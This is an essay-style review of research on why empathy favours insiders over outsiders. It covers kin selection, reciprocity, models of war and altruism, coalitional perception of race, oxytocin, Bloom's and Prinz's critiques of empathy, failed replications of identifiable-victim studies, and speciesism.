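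The average gap in empathy was small, 80.7 for Americans against 78.3 for Arabs (*d* = 0.23). But participants with larger gaps did less for Arabs on every measure, with correlations of at least .24. Hungarians judging refugees and Greeks judging Germans showed a similar pattern. In all three samples, Bruneau and colleagues found that empathy for outsiders was associated with better treatment of them, and empathy for insiders with worse treatment of outsiders, even among people with the same level of general empathic concern. A warm-hearted person may therefore treat outsiders badly if most of her warmth goes to her own group. This may also help explain the weak correlation that Vachon and colleagues found, since a general empathy score combines feelings that have opposite effects.

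None of these studies changed how much empathy participants felt, so the empathy gap may be a symptom of hostility rather than a cause of it. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* argues that people's attention, beliefs and motives narrow the focus of their empathy, and that parochial bias is not intrinsic to empathy itself.

### Withheld help and active harm

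Bruneau and colleagues use "passive harm" to mean preventing others from easing an outgroup's suffering. Pacific Standard's *The Many Sides of Empathy* gives the example of refusing aid that could thwart a terrorist attack. Passive harm goes further than keeping one's own money but falls short of an attack, and the participants only had to endorse it. The experiments with Elaine, the Zurich fans and the injured runner, like most of the money games, concern help that people gave or withheld. Evidence on active harm is thinner and points to a weaker effect. Vachon's correlation is small and does not concern groups, and Halevy's players mostly avoided hurting outsiders when they had an alternative. People therefore help outsiders less when they feel less for them, but these experiments do not show that weaker feeling alone leads people to attack outsiders.

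Withholding help can still make it easier for someone else to do harm. Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr showed how in a 2006 experiment with members of two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea. One player received 10 kina, the local currency, and could share it with a second player who had nothing. A third player, who had 5 kina of his own, watched and could spend up to 2 of them to punish the first player for a selfish division. Each kina he spent took 3 from the first player.

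The third players spent much more to punish selfishness when the victim came from their own group, regardless of the selfish player's group. The first players seem to have anticipated some of this partiality. They expected leniency from a third player of their own group, and they were selfish more often when one was watching.

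## Why does empathy have a boundary?

The third players in Papua New Guinea spent their own money on behalf of strangers, and spent more when the stranger belonged to their own group. This raises the questions of why people pay to help someone else at all, and why they are less willing to do so for outsiders. The explanations also differ on whether the boundary between insiders and outsiders can move. If people cared only for those who share their genes, for example, an injured runner's shirt should make no difference to a Manchester United supporter.

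### Relatives and partners

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative. A gene that makes its carrier helpful can spread even if the carrier has fewer children as a result, provided the person she helps is likely enough to carry a copy of it. Hamilton's rule gives the condition:

*rb > c*

Here *c* is how many fewer surviving children the helper has as a result of helping, and *b* is how many more the recipient has. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the two share a given gene through a recent common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and about zero for strangers.

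Suppose a forager shares food with a man, which lowers the number of children she can expect to raise by 0.2 and raises his number by 1. If he is her brother, their relatedness (*r* = 0.5) times his benefit (*b* = 1) is 0.5, which is more than her loss of 0.2, so selection favours sharing. If he is her cousin, *rb* is only 0.125, and selection favours sharing only if the food would bring him more than 1.6 extra children. If he is an unrelated stranger, *r* is zero, so no benefit to him is large enough.

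People don't compare *rb* with *c* before helping someone, so selection would instead favour tender feelings towards people who show signs of kinship, such as having grown up in the same household. The boundary should therefore move only when those signs mislead, as they do when unrelated children grow up together. Kinship probably explains why feeling is strongest within families, but as Choi and Bowles (2007) point out in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, it can't explain the giving in Papua New Guinea. Each kina cost the giver exactly what the recipient gained, so *b* equals *c*, and *rb* cannot exceed *c* even if everyone in the group is an identical twin, with an *r* of 1.

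Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that helping a non-relative can benefit the helper if the favour is likely to be returned. In the simplest case, two partners help each other until one of them stops, and helping benefits the helper when *wb > c*, where *w* is the chance that they will meet again. With the same values of *b* and *c* as before, the forager should feed anyone she has more than a one in five chance of meeting again. That includes her neighbour but not a passing trader with a one in ten chance of returning. On this account, the boundary depends on whom people expect to deal with again, and it should move when outsiders become regular partners.

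Rusch and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this explanation well. Players in a repeated game at first cooperated equally with insiders and outsiders, and they favoured insiders only after coming to expect more cooperation from them. But the schoolboys in Bristol favoured their own group although they knew only code numbers and could get nothing back. They may have been following a habit learned in groups where favours are returned. Dying for a nation or a religion is harder to explain this way, and *Dying the right-way?*, a study of extremist propaganda, argues that neither kinship nor reciprocity can account for such sacrifices.

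### How war could favour altruism

Choi and Bowles turned Darwin's idea about in-group love and out-group hate into a simulation of 20 groups of foragers, each with 26 people in a generation. Every simulated person inherits two traits. Altruists pay to benefit their own group, and parochials are hostile to other groups, which is stronger than merely caring less about them. Only people with both traits fight, because parochials who are not altruists won't risk their lives for the group. Each generation goes through four steps:

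1. The groups meet in pairs. If the shares of tolerant (non-parochial) people in two groups are *t₁* and *t₂*, their meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − *t₁t₂*. In a peaceful meeting, tolerant people gain from dealing with each other and parochials gain nothing.
2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the gap between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups therefore rarely fight.
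3. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the side with more fighters wins, a share of the losing group equal to 2.5 times the gap dies too, and the winners' children take the empty places. Otherwise the war is a draw.
4. Each altruist pays 0.01 to produce 0.02 for the group, of which she gets back less than 0.001. People have children in proportion to their payoffs, and a quarter of the new generation moves to another group.

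If half the people in each of two groups are tolerant, and parochial altruists make up 40% of one group and 20% of the other, a meeting between them turns hostile with probability 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A hostile meeting becomes a war with probability 0.2, so the overall chance of war is 15%. If the stronger group wins, half of the weaker group's survivors die.

Within any group, parochial altruists do worse than other members because they make sacrifices for the common good, miss out on trade and may die in battle. They can spread anyway because wars are mostly between groups with many parochial altruists and groups with few, so the winners' gains go largely to other parochial altruists. Neither altruism nor parochialism could have spread without the other.

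The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. In the peaceful state those figures were 4% and 24%. The population could switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

### Did early humans fight enough?

In the warlike state, 3.6% of the simulated population died in war each generation. Choi and Bowles considered this modest because their estimate for early humans was more than three times as high. Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, questioned whether nomadic foragers fought wars much at all. In the best early descriptions of 21 such societies, they counted 148 lethal events, 69 of them among the Tiwi of Australia. Where the record was clear, 55% of the events involved one killer and one victim.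 Many were quarrels over a woman or revenge on a particular killer. Excluding the Tiwi, only about 15% of the events were disputes between groups. In 10 of the 21 societies, no killing involved more than one attacker.

Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, replied that Fry and Söderberg had measured the wrong thing, because the model doesn't require most killings to be acts of war. It requires that some groups sometimes fight, that groups with more altruists tend to win, and that enough people die in the fighting. In his own archaeological and ethnographic data, conflict between groups caused an average of 14% of all deaths, or 13% without two estimates that Fry and Söderberg disputed. He added that their sample left out settled foragers, some of whom fought a great deal, and that the societies in it already lived under states that tried to suppress fighting.

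Bowles is right that a society can have mostly personal killings and still lose enough people in raids to affect selection. But his average rests on 23 estimates from places where researchers could determine the causes of death, and that is thin evidence about tens of thousands of years. The average also can't show that the more altruistic side usually won. The review *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that competing theories trace human cooperation to shared childcare and foraging instead of war.

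According to Böhm and colleagues, most scholars now find the genetic version of the model implausible. A cultural version, in which people's preferences shift within a lifetime or a few generations, is still possible, but the evidence is mixed. Böhm's team compared Nyangatom people in Ethiopia who lived near hostile neighbours with Nyangatom who lived several days' walk away. Those near the hostile neighbours were more generous to fellow Nyangatom (*d* = 0.40) but no more parochial (*d* = 0.07). Rusch and colleagues report a study in Northern Ireland in which people gave less to charity during an outbreak of violence, even when the donations went to their own side.

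In another of Böhm's studies, Americans were slightly more parochial when they saw more conflict between two groups (*d* = 0.14). So the same person could be more parochial, for example, between Republicans and Democrats than between men and women. This fits poorly with Choi and Bowles's simulation, in which a single trait governed each person's hostility to every other group. But they did not claim that the genes in their simulation exist, and they accepted that teaching can redirect or override parochialism.

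### Keeping track of sides

Even if evolution made people partial to their own side, they still have to work out who is on it. *Can race be erased?* (Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides, 2001) argues that people notice race because it can be a clue to whose side someone is on. Ancestral foragers travelled on foot and would almost never have met anyone of another race, so natural selection could not have built a mechanism for detecting it. But they did need to know who was allied with whom, and a mind that tracks alliances will pick up any noticeable feature that predicts them, such as dress, dialect or, in a segregated society, skin colour.

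To test this, Kurzban's team showed participants photographs of eight young men, paired with remarks from a quarrel between two basketball teams. Each team had two Black and two white players. In a surprise test, participants then had to match each remark to its speaker. People more easily confuse speakers they have mentally grouped together, so someone who often credits a Black player's remark to another Black player has been sorting by race. In one version all the men wore the same colour, and participants could tell the teams apart only by what the players said. In the second, one team wore grey shirts and the other wore yellow.

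On a scale from 0 to 1, the shirts raised sorting by team from 0.31 to 0.79 and lowered sorting by race from 0.67 to 0.49. Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (*Can race really be erased?*, 2014) repeated the experiment with 463 people, having published their plan beforehand. Sorting by race fell again, but only a third to a half as much as in the two original comparisons (*r* = 0.09, against 0.18 and 0.28). Other researchers had already tried repeating the experiment and found a similarly small drop, which was not statistically significant.

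Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, found a more basic problem. Both versions of the original experiment had mixed-race teams, so comparing them showed the effect of adding coloured shirts, not of adding alliances that cut across race. He ran the missing comparison, using a baseline in which the same men wore the same shirts but belonged to no teams. In a separate experiment, Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, used groups that cooperated peacefully and had no common enemy.

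| People in the photographs | Alliances added | Sorting by race without them | Sorting by race with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (Pietraszewski) | rival basketball teams | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Men (Pietraszewski and colleagues) | peaceful groups | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Women (Pietraszewski and colleagues) | peaceful groups | 0.50 | 0.08 |

When Pietraszewski added rival teams, sorting by sex fell less than sorting by race, and the peaceful groups did not affect sorting by sex. So the teams probably did not just distract people from everything else. The better-designed tests therefore support the coalition account more strongly than the famous test did.

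Experiments on how people sort faces do not measure what those people feel. Brain studies have conflicting results on whether joining a new team narrows the racial gap in responses to other people's pain, so brief new alliances may change how people group others more easily than they change whom people feel for.

### Oxytocin

Some researchers have looked for a hormonal cause of the boundary. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues tested oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and bonding, in *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Regulates Parochial Altruism in Intergroup Conflict Among Humans* (2010). They gave men a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo, then had them play Halevy's game with the harmless and harmful pools. Oxytocin raised contributions to the harmless pool but not to the harmful one. In a follow-up, it also made men less cooperative towards an outgroup that could hurt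 their own side. A year later, in *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism*, De Dreu's team asked Dutch men whether they would sacrifice one person to save several. Men who had taken oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name than someone with a foreign one, while the placebo group showed no such difference.

These findings now look doubtful. Researchers disagree about how much of the hormone in a nasal spray reaches the brain. Hasse Walum, Irwin Waldman and Larry Young concluded in 2016 that most studies of the spray were too small to detect realistic effects, and that most of the published findings were probably false. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues tested the best-known claim about oxytocin, that it makes people more trusting, on several hundred men and found no overall effect. De Dreu's experiments are therefore a poor basis for a biological theory of parochialism,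 although neither result refutes them directly. Even if the effects are real, they don't determine where the boundary falls, because the experimenters chose which groups to compare.

### The effort of feeling

The psychologist Jamil Zaki, in *Empathy: A Motivated Account* (2014), argued that people often approach or avoid empathy depending on whether they expect it to benefit or harm them. They may avoid it because sharing pain hurts, because feeling sorry for a beggar may lead them to give him money, or because sympathy for a rival makes it harder to beat him. They may seek it out to get close to someone or to think of themselves as kind. They can limit it by crossing the street, looking away, or deciding that the beggar is to blame for his poverty. People usually have fewer reasons to empathize with outsiders, and they have an added reason not to empathize with rivals. The boundary should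 therefore move when these reasons change.

In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Daryl Cameron and colleagues (2019) tested whether people avoid empathy because it takes mental effort. Participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards showing photographs of people, many of them in distress. For one deck, they were asked to feel what the person was feeling, and for the other, to describe the person's outward appearance. Neither choice cost any money. Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, participants tended to avoid the empathy deck. They also rated empathizing as more effortful and unpleasant than describing, and thought they were worse at it. When the researchers led some participants to believe they were good at empathizing, the avoidance disappeared.

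Later studies, mostly by overlapping teams, repeated the finding. *Caring Is Costly* (2022), by Julian Scheffer, Cameron and Michael Inzlicht, found that people also avoided feeling compassion, but less for those close to them than for distant others. This result bears most directly on the boundary, because the other experiments mainly show that people avoid empathy for strangers in general. Participants in those experiments also had little reason to make the effort, since sharing the feelings of someone in a photograph does that person no good. The same avoidance may partly explain why feeling fades as the number of victims grows.

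### Capacity or choice

If people cannot feel much for outsiders, only rules can protect outsiders from them. If people could feel more but usually have no reason to, changing their alliances or incentives should help, and so might the friendships that contact experiments try to create.

Some evidence suggests a limit to how far the boundary can move. The racial gap in the brain's response to other people's pain can persist after people join a new team, and some of it appears within a fraction of a second, which leaves little time for a decision. In *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals*, De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden (2015) found in an experiment with 95 people that parochial altruism was strongest in those whose self-control had been weakened by a mentally tiring task. These findings suggest that partiality can come easily and that restraining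 it takes effort.

But even a quick response can depend on circumstances. Sheng and Han altered an early brain response just by asking people to attend to what others felt. *The role of external factors in affect-sharing and their neural bases* (Gamble, Henry and colleagues, 2024), a review of 15 years of brain research, concludes that sharing a feeling depends on the other person and the situation as well as on the observer's ability. Behaviour can change too, as it did when the United supporters stopped for a Liverpool fan. This evidence suggests that the boundary is not an inability to feel for a particular kind of person.

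The evidence best fits the view that people have limited effort and attention, which they tend to give to relatives, partners and allies. Circumstances can change who counts as an ally, but they can't remove the limit. Someone who is nobody's relative, partner or ally, like the runner in the plain shirt, still has to rely on rules rather than empathy.

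## Does empathy's narrow focus make it a poor moral guide?

In *Against Empathy*, Bloom argues that people should set empathy aside in moral decisions, even when they feel plenty of it. He means affective empathy and has nothing against kindness, and he accepts Batson's finding that empathy makes people more likely to help. He objects that empathy leads them to help some people at the expense of others.

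### Bloom's case

The argument starts from a limit on how many people we can empathize with at once. Bloom asks readers to feel the pain of someone they know who is in trouble, while also feeling that of a second person with different troubles, and then a third. He thinks nobody can manage more than one or two. Since far more people than that need help, anyone guided by empathy will feel for a few of them and overlook the rest.

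The few people we empathize with tend to be nearby and similar to us. In 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. More schoolchildren were murdered in Chicago that year, but Bloom, a white professor and father from Connecticut, admits that he had never thought about them until he looked up the figure. Strangers sent Newtown enough toys to fill a warehouse. The town was fairly wealthy, but it also received millions of dollars, some of it from much poorer people.

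People need someone in particular to empathize with, so empathy also can't help them judge how much numbers matter. Suppose a faulty vaccine makes an eight-year-old girl very ill, but a dozen other children would die if the vaccination programme stopped. People can empathize with the girl and her parents but not with the dozen, because nobody knows who those children would be. To conclude that the programme should continue, people have to use something other than empathy.

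Finally, pity for a victim can lead to cruelty towards whoever hurt them, or towards that person's whole group. In an interview with Kirkpatrick for the magazine Guernica, Bloom described an experiment he ran with Nick Stagnaro. They told participants about an imaginary case of kidnapping and torture in the Middle East and asked how the American government should respond, with options ranging from doing nothing to a ground invasion. People who scored higher on a standard empathy test wanted harsher retaliation. This is only a correlation, and the participants' choices had no real consequences. The result also seems to conflict with Vachon's meta-analysis, cited by Bloom himself, which found that more empathic people were slightly less aggressive. But the two findings could both be true if empathy makes people less likely to hurt those they feel for and more willing to hurt others on a victim's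 behalf.

Bloom wants people to rely instead on compassion guided by reasoning. He told Big Think that people can reason about how to reach a goal, but reasoning can't give them the goal, so they also have to care. A compassionate donor can value the lives of starving children and send money without imagining what it is like to starve. Bloom also doubts that good intentions are enough to overcome bias. He prefers procedures like those of orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, so that the judges hear only the playing.

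### Moral judgement without empathy

Bloom's argument leaves open whether people could be moral with no empathy at all. In *Against Empathy*, which shares its title with Bloom's essay, the philosopher Prinz (2011) argues that they could. He agrees with Hume that moral judgements consist of feelings, but thinks Hume picked the wrong feeling. Someone who empathizes with a robbed woman feels vulnerable and despairing, while someone who judges that the robber did wrong feels angry with him.

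Prinz adds that people often feel this anger without empathizing first. A robbery victim is outraged, but it makes little sense to say that he empathizes with himself. People also condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone who suffers from it.

Prinz argues that punishment can teach children that hurting others is wrong, even without empathy. A girl who is shouted at or sent to her room for hitting another child feels frightened, sad and less loved, and comes to associate those feelings with hitting. Psychopaths lack both empathy and moral understanding, but their lack of empathy may not be what prevents them from learning morality. They also feel unusually little fear and sadness, so punishment may not teach them. Bloom considers autistic people a better test, because he believes that they tend to have little empathy but often have strong moral codes. Prinz notes, however, that the evidence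 about empathy in autism is inconsistent.

Prinz's examples show that people can make moral judgements without empathizing each time, but not that those judgements would protect the same people as judgements made with empathy. For example, a girl whose parents punish her only for hitting children from her own village may not learn that it is wrong to hit anyone else.

Prinz also claims that empathy is a weak motive. An experiment with 474 people gives this some support. Asking participants to take a stranger's perspective made them feel more empathy for him, but they didn't split ten euros with him more generously. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, reply that this claim conflicts with Prinz's objection that empathy leads people to favour their friends unfairly, because empathy must motivate people if it has that effect.

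The alternatives to empathy aren't clearly fairer either. Prinz would rely on emotions such as anger and guilt, but the third players in Papua New Guinea, who presumably punished selfishness out of something like anger, spent more on punishment when the victim came from their own group. A Cato Institute review quotes Bloom as admitting that anger, guilt, shame and gratitude have the same "spotlight nature" as empathy.

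People's reasoning can be biased too. In *Empathy and its discontents*, a commentary on Bloom, Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017) attribute the preference for helping a few compatriots over many foreigners to a sense of responsibility. They also note that people would rather save 20 lives out of 25 than 22 out of 300, which they attribute to a faulty weighing of costs and benefits, not to emotion.

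### A place on the waiting list

The best experimental evidence for Bloom's complaint about fairness comes from a 1995 study by Batson and his colleagues. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was on the waiting list of a charity that tried to make the lives of dying children more comfortable. The researchers asked some participants to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Participants could then move her to the group that would get help immediately, but this meant passing over children who needed help more urgently or had waited longer. Of those asked to listen objectively, 33% moved her up, compared with 73% of those asked to imagine her feelings.

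Another experiment in the same paper suggests that empathy changed what participants did without changing their idea of what was right. They assigned other people to more or less pleasant tasks, and those who felt for one worker tended to favour that worker. Yet even those who showed favouritism agreed with everyone else that it was less fair and less moral. Hume similarly observed that the passions often don't follow a corrected judgement.

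The study is weaker evidence against empathy in particular, because the empathic concern that Batson studies is closer to the compassion Bloom recommends. Prinz, in a companion paper, *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality*, would call it "concern". The participants may have wronged the other children because they cared about Sheri, whether or not they shared her pain.

The participants also heard an interview only with Sheri. If they had heard one with a child higher on the list, they might have kept the order. So the experiment shows that feeling for one person can override a fair rule, but not that people always feel for the wrong person.

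### One girl or many children

A famous experiment supports Bloom's claim that empathy favours one person over many. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid 121 people at an American university five dollars each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read statistics about hunger in Africa, and others saw a picture of a little girl with a short description of her. All donations would go towards the same food crisis. Half the participants in each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. The table shows the average donations.

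| What participants saw | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| The girl | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

People gave more than twice as much when they saw the girl. The lesson removed the difference, but only by making them less generous to her. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought reduces sympathy for one person without creating any for the many. This would count against Bloom's remedy, since he hopes reasoning will direct kindness to where it does the most good.

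Even at face value, the experiment provides little evidence about empathy. Participants rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and how far they thought they had a duty to help. Those who saw the girl did not score significantly higher than those who read the statistics.

The main result has not held up either. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024) and found no difference in donations between participants who saw a girl and those who saw statistics. In the original, this difference accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the new estimate as zero, with an upper limit of 0.3%. If people don't give more to a named child, there is also little reason to believe that a lesson makes them give less.

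A second classic study also failed to replicate. In 2005 Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that a single child with a name and a face evoked more distress and raised more money than a single unidentified child or a group of children. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) published their plan and then repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans. Participants were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

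A very small effect could still exist. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled earlier experiments and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping. An effect of that size explains about 0.25% of the variation in helping, which is just within the range Maier and colleagues allow. Individual victims sometimes attract large sums, as when Americans sent over $700,000 for a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. But most children in trouble never make the news, so this case is better evidence of the effect of publicity than of how people respond to a name and a photograph.

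### Eight refugees

People's concern can also fail to grow in proportion to the number of victims when all the victims are equally identifiable. Suppose we rate a woman's concern for one hungry child at 10. If she cared equally about every child, her concern for eight would be 80. If it rises only to 15, she is insensitive to scale, though she still cares more about the eight than the one. If it drops below 10, she shows what researchers call compassion fade.

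Västfjäll and colleagues cite their own experiments from 2014, in which participants' feelings were strongest and their donations largest for a single child. Participants' reports and bodily responses both pointed to a drop in compassion when there were more children. Failing to give more to a larger group is not always a mistake, however, because five dollars buys the same amount of food whether eight children are hungry or eight million.

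In 2011 Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne tested whether people are unable to feel more compassion for a group than for one person, or would rather not. Participants read about either one or eight child refugees from Darfur. Those who read about eight felt less compassion only if they expected the researchers to ask them for a donation afterwards. In a second experiment, this drop appeared only in people who were good at controlling their emotions. In a third, it appeared when participants were told to keep their emotions down, but not when they were told to let themselves feel.

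If people could not feel for eight children at once, neither the expected request nor the instructions should have mattered. Their compassion seems to have faded because they wanted to avoid a cost, as Zaki's theory would predict. This is a good answer to the claim that compassion must fall as numbers rise, but it does little to answer the objection that empathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people in need. Feeling as much for eight children as for one, or even somewhat more, is still far from feeling eight times as much. And since helping many people usually does cost something, a policymaker who relied on feeling would probably still neglect them.

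Persson and Savulescu think people can deliberately correct for this. They suggest vividly imagining the suffering of one randomly chosen member of a large group, then reminding oneself that every other member's suffering is just as real. People could also imagine the suffering of someone whose looks repel them, once they realize that his looks don't make his pain matter less. Sheng and Han's experiment, in which a simple instruction raised the response to other-race pain, helps their case. But they admit that concern for a large group would still fall well short of what it should be. They also define empathy as imagining a feeling without having it, so they are defending something milder than what Bloom attacks. Their method uses empathy to produce concern for one person and reasoning to extend it to the rest, so they disagree little with Bloom about the need for reasoning.

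### Training people to care

Much of Bloom's case for compassion rests on work by Tania Singer, Olga Klimecki and the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard. In a brain scanner, Ricard meditated on compassion for people who were suffering. The brain areas that usually respond to others' pain did not become more active, and he called the experience warm and positive. When he instead shared their suffering, those areas responded, and he said it "very quickly became intolerable".

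Klimecki and Singer then trained 25 women who, unlike Ricard, had not spent years meditating. After training in empathy, the women felt worse when they watched videos of people in distress, and their insula and cingulate responded more. After they went on to train in compassion, their negative feelings returned to the starting level and their positive feelings rose. Activity also increased in other brain areas, including the ventral striatum, the same reward area that responded when football fans saw a rival in pain, so we can't tell from the scans alone that the women felt kindly. The women's own reports are better evidence, but they all learned empathy before compassion, which may have affected the results.

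Compassion training may also change behaviour. In 2011 Susanne Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer found that people helped strangers more in a computer game after a day of compassion training, while people trained in a memory technique did not. This supports Bloom's view that people can care without sharing pain, and that caring is easier to keep up. But these experiments did not compare help for insiders with help for outsiders, so they don't show that compassion is less parochial than empathy.

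Other evidence suggests that compassion is parochial too. It fades as the number of people in need grows, it probably moved Sheri up the list, and in Scheffer's experiments people avoided it more for distant others than for those close to them. Rousseau made much the same complaint about compassion that Bloom makes about empathy, according to the Claremont Review of Books. Training might still widen compassion, since many exercises ask people to extend warmth from a friend to a stranger and then to someone they dislike. In 2014 Yoona Kang, Jeremy Gray and John Dovidio reported that six weeks of such practice reduced implicit bias against Black people and homeless people. But when Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil pooled studies of meditation in 2018, they found no reliable effect on prejudice. Compassion itself rose only in studies where one of the researchers had taught the course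 or the comparison group had been on a waiting list.

Bloom concedes in his book that many of his arguments against empathy also apply to compassion. He can reply that he recommends compassion only when reasoning guides it. But then the reasoning makes the decisions fairer, and it could do the same for empathy. Västfjäll and colleagues call empathy and compassion "equally poor" guides without deliberate analysis.

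### What survives of the critique

Bloom is right that the strength of a person's feeling is a bad measure of how much someone else's suffering matters. The waiting-list study and the intergroup gap in empathy are much stronger evidence for this than the experiments on named children. He is also right that sharing pain is tiring and often unnecessary for helping. His claim that compassion avoids empathy's biases has little support, and the claim that empathy contributes to cruelty is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Prinz is right that people can condemn a wrong without empathizing with its victim, but only if the rule they have learned covers that victim.

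None of this requires people to get rid of empathy, which Prinz hopes they might do. Västfjäll and colleagues cite the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian boy who lay dead on a Turkish beach. An image like that can lead someone to set up a monthly donation that continues long after the emotion has gone and also helps children nobody has photographed. Empathy prompts the donation, and a charity with sensible rules decides where the money goes. Similarly, a waiting list can set the order in which sick children are treated, provided that people who have just heard Sheri's interview cannot change it.

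## How far does concern reach to other animals?

A charity's waiting list can protect a child nobody has met, because the people who wrote its rules think every sick child counts. Far fewer rules protect pigs or hens, so their treatment depends more on what people feel for them, which varies greatly between species.

### Distance in the family tree

*Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre, 2019) tested whether people feel less for a species the longer ago its ancestors split from ours. The split came about 6.7 million years ago for chimpanzees and about 1.5 billion years ago for plants. The study used four photographs of each of 52 species, including humans, four plants and a fungus. It left out domestic animals because people may have bred them partly for their appeal.

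Each online volunteer saw 22 pairs of photographs of organisms, with no names or other information. Some volunteers picked the organism whose feelings or emotions they thought they could understand better, while the others picked the one whose life they would save first. The analysis covered 2,347 European adults. A species' score was the share of its appearances in which people chose it, so an average species would score about 0.5.

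Scores for understanding ranged from 0.91 to 0.12. They fell with evolutionary distance from humans, up to species whose ancestors split from our line about 611 million years ago, although the turning point could lie anywhere from 518 to 703 million. Lampreys, which are jawless fish, split off at around that time, and more distant relatives scored no lower on average. Scores for saving a life followed a similar curve, which flattened at about 565 million years, and the two scores were closely correlated (*r* = 0.87). Miralles and colleagues call the understanding score empathy, but a question about understanding feelings is closer to a measure of cognitive empathy.

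The volunteers saw only pictures, so they must have responded to resemblance rather than ancestry. Sea stars and their kin are more closely related to us than jellyfish are, but they have no visible head, and people claimed to understand them no better than jellyfish. The tick and the oak were also exceptions, as people were much less willing to save a tick than its relatives and more willing to save an oak than other plants.

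Because one organism in each pair had to lose, the scores rank the organisms but don't measure how much people felt for them. People may still have felt something for an organism that scored 0.12. The curve also can't explain how people treat farm animals. The ancestors of dogs and pigs split from ours at the same time, yet many Europeans keep dogs as companions and eat pigs.

### Humans first

Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, developed a scale to measure speciesism in individuals. People rate their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7, including one that humans have the right to use animals however they want. In a sample of 1,108 Americans, the average was 3.64, slightly closer to disagreement than agreement. When 333 people took the test again after four weeks, their new scores correlated strongly with their first ones (*r* = 0.88).

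People who scored higher on speciesism reported less empathic concern (*r* = −0.46) and more racist (0.32) and sexist (0.41) attitudes. They were also more in favour of some groups dominating others (0.42), and the link with racism disappeared once the researchers controlled for this preference. Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism is a prejudice like the others. The correlations are modest, however. The link with racism accounts for only about 10% of the variation, so many people who put humans first are not especially racist. Concern for animals also doesn't always go with concern in general. When 99 British students chose between helping a charity for homeless people and one seeking legal rights for chimpanzees, those who picked the homeless charity scored higher on empathic concern.

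In another study, 140 Americans divided 100 points between pairs of charities, and the researchers donated $100 in proportion to the points. Participants also rated each group's intelligence and capacity to suffer from 0 to 100.

| Charities for | Points | Intelligence | Capacity to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans / animals | 68 / 32 | 88 / 40 | 97 / 84 |
| Severely mentally disabled humans / chimpanzees | 72 / 28 | 54 / 67 | 90 / 92 |
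| Dogs / pigs | 69 / 31 | 55 / 51 | 91 / 87 |

Participants thought the chimpanzees were more intelligent than the disabled humans and could suffer about as much, but gave them the smallest share in the table. Beliefs about animals' minds therefore can't fully explain the preference for humans.

In a later study, *Humans first* (2022), Caviola and colleagues found that most adults would save a human before a chimpanzee with the same mental capacities. Participants also gave mental capacity more weight when comparing animals than when comparing humans. Many thought that members of any species should put their own kind first, while others thought humans were worth more. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people want stronger protection for humans even when those humans can no longer suffer.

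### What children choose

If this preference were fixed from birth, young children should share it. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults which of two sinking boats' passengers they would save. Participants could choose one boat or say that they couldn't decide.

| Passengers | Children | Adults |
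|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | 35% human, 28% dog | 85% human, 8% dog |
| One human or one pig | 57% human, 18% pig | 93% human, 3% pig |
| One human or 100 dogs | 71% saved the dogs | 61% saved the human |

In the study, 61% of adults chose to save one human over 100 dogs, not almost all of them, as stated in the paper's summary. The gap between children and adults is still very large. Both groups gave similar ratings of how clever humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so the gap didn't arise because children think more highly of animals' minds. It also remained when a smaller sample was asked what a man who always does the right thing would do.

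Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, tested American and Spanish children and adults with a story about a magical snowfall that made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so, though all could feel pain equally. When a clever person and an equally clever monkey were drowning, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14 on a scale from −1 (everyone saves the person) to 1 (everyone saves the monkey). The Spanish averages were −0.60 for adults and −0.18 for children. So children seem to care less than adults about species itself.

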